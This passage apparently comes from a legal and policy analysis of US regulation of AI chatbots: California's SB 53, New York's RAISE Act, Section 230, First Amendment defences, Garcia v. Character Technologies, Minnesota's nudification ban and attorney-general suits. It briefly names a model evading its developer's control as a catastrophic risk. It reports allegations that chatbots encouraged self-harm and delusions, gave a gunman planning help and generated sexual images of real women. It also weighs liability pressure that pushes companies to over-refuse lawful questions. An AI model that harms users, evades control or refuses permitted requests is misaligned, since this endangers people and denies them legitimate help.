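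The two laws define *catastrophic risk* in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
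- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Ordinary harmful content, such as fake nudes, defamation, racist abuse, election lies and advice on hiding an eating disorder, falls outside this definition however many people it reaches. A chatbot that encouraged 60 teenagers to harm themselves in separate conversations would also fall outside it, because there would be no single incident and encouraging self-harm is not one of the three kinds of conduct. Fraud comes closest, since an AI agent that stole more than $1 billion by deceiving people in one operation without human supervision would qualify, but a model that writes scripts for human scammers would not.

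The American definition includes, in some form, three of the four risks that the EU code requires providers to assess. It omits harmful manipulation, the only one of the four close to content moderation. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

Under both laws, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects the model from theft. When it releases a model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The developer chooses the commitments in its framework, but breaking them violates the law.

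The laws differ mainly in how they are enforced. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
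| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The first version of New York's law was much stricter. It prohibited releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly outside audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The law now mostly requires disclosure. A developer that honestly reported a serious risk could still release the model without breaking either law, as long as its own framework allowed that. A similar Illinois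 law, SB 315, will require independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The frontier-model laws address content only by requiring the release report to list any general restrictions on how people may use the model, which could include a ban on sexual images of real people. But the laws' own rules against misleading statements cover only catastrophic risk and the developer's framework, so they would not punish a company for failing to enforce that ban.

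### Whose information, and is it speech?

One obstacle to a state content duty for chatbots would be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection is broad. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while the store carried many fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. The plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

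Section 230 may not cover generated output, because anyone responsible even in part for creating information counts as its provider. The builder therefore has a good argument that the chatbot's false claim about him was the company's own. His argument would be weaker if the chatbot had accurately quoted a web page. The question is not fully settled, as with the DSA's exemption for hosts.

The second obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. It applies to private lawsuits as well as statutes, because a court uses government power when it awards damages. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes a case in which two mushroom pickers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their suit against the publisher,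 reasoning that the threat of liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

FIRE fears that chatbot companies facing such suits will stop answering practical questions about teeth, bathroom chemicals or leaky roofs. That is plausible, since refusing to answer rarely leads to a lawsuit. But unlike a publisher, which prints the same text for everybody, a companion chatbot replies to one child for months and can adapt to what the child tells it. FIRE accepts that chatbots may raise different First Amendment questions when they act as search engines, companions or agents.

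### Garcia and the line between design and ideas

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the leading case on AI companions, a Florida mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that he had become addicted to the app. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the chatbot in the case as inspired by *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit.

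The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". But she also let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output, as a report published by MTSU, a university in Tennessee, explains. These positions are hard to reconcile, because it is unclear what users would have a right to receive if the output is not speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this part of the order weird. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the judge was wrong.

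Her ruling on product liability may matter more. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* reports that the app counts as a product for alleged defects in its design, but not in the ideas or expressions within it. The judge also allowed claims against Google for allegedly helping to develop the app, so similar suits may reach companies that do not run the chatbot.

The line between design and ideas is easy to draw in some cases. The parents of the 15-year-old girl whose companion explained how to hide skipped meals would be objecting to the app's design if they argued that it never checked her age or kept sending messages to bring her back. They would be objecting to its content if they challenged the advice itself. The line is harder to draw if they argued that the company should have trained the model to respond differently to a child who wants to starve herself, because training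 is a design decision meant to change what the model expresses. Courts will have to decide many cases like this.

*Garcia* is a weak precedent because it is one trial judge's decision, made before either side had presented evidence, and the parties later settled. But it shows that such a suit can survive long enough to give a company a strong reason to settle.

OpenAI is now contesting the same points in Florida, where plaintiffs have sued over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that free speech does not shield the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI answers that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).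 The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The case resembles the mushroom book case if ChatGPT only passed on facts, but the comparison is less convincing if it helped the gunman work out a plan.

### Minnesota's ban and the Grok lawsuits

Minnesota's law targets the tool itself, banning AI technology that adds realistic intimate parts to a picture of a real person, much as the EU now does. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that companies face penalties of up to $500,000 and that victims can sue for damages. All but one of the state's legislators voted for the law. xAI sued in late July 2026, arguing that it was an overbroad, content-based ban on speech.

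On 4 September the trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Neither order settles whether the ban is constitutional. Masnick (2026), a critic of Musk, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*. Because he objects to the drafting, his criticism leaves open whether a narrower ban would survive.

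Women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations are suing xAI. *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause one proposed class action or move it to Texas. Another suit, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive images as training data. If that were proved, the harm would start in the model as well as in the app, but SB 53 would still not apply to it.

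The influencer Ashley St. Clair sued in New York over explicit images of her that Grok generated, and xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that her New York suit breached its terms of service. Clough (2026) reports in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* that the Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's case. A company can thus make a victim who has an account with it litigate in two courts. xAI's argument should be much weaker against a woman who never agreed to the terms.

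### Companion laws and the attorneys general

States have had more success with rules on how companion chatbots behave. The Paypers describes a New York law, enforced since 2025, that requires operators to regularly remind users that they are talking to a bot and to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts. California also has a companion-chatbot law, SB 243. In October 2026, New York's governor signed another law to protect minors. From June 2027, it will restrict emotionally manipulative or sycophantic replies, deceptively human-like behaviour, and encouragement of suicide or disordered eating.

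The New York law on minors would address the girl's conversation directly. Unlike most duties under Britain's Online Safety Act, its protection does not seem to depend on a sharing button. It also does not seem to require a finding that her problem is systemic.

State attorneys general have also brought lawsuits. Tech Policy Press reported that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

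These suits are well designed for the First Amendment problem because the Constitution does not protect false advertising. The states can challenge what OpenAI told parents about ChatGPT without first proving that ChatGPT's answers are not speech. A victory on that ground would have limits, though, because OpenAI could comply by advertising more cautiously without changing the chatbot.

### Can Washington override the states?

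In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Cooley wrote in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force unless Congress or the courts acted.

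Congress does not appear to have done so since. New York has opened its registration portal for large developers, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), written after the state announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, still gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law, so a federal statute could replace it quickly. The companion laws face a different risk because companies can also challenge them under the First Amendment, as xAI did in Minnesota without waiting for the federal government.

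### Clear duties and private harm

Keeping the two kinds of duty apart makes them easier to apply. A social network knows when it received a removal request and when the 48 hours end, and a developer can tell from its computing records and accounts whether the frontier laws apply. Nobody has to decide whether fake nudes are "specific to high-impact capabilities", as providers must under the EU's code. The split also puts less pressure on speech, which is important given China's test questions, because neither the Take It Down Act nor the frontier laws give officials a reason to ask a chatbot to refuse lawful subjects.

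The burden falls on people harmed in private conversations. The man can make his picture at home without breaking the Take It Down Act, the builder has to sue for defamation, and the girl's protection depends on which state she lives in. Lawsuits can fill part of the gap, but they come after the harm, and a settlement may not establish a rule for other companies. FIRE cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

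The advantage for free speech also shrinks if those cases succeed, because a company that cannot predict which answers a jury will punish has reason to refuse more than a clear statute would require. A narrow law, such as a ban on encouraging children to starve themselves, would probably be better for speech than uncertain liability for everything a chatbot writes. New York's law on minors is broader, and a court may find "sycophantic" too vague for a legal duty.
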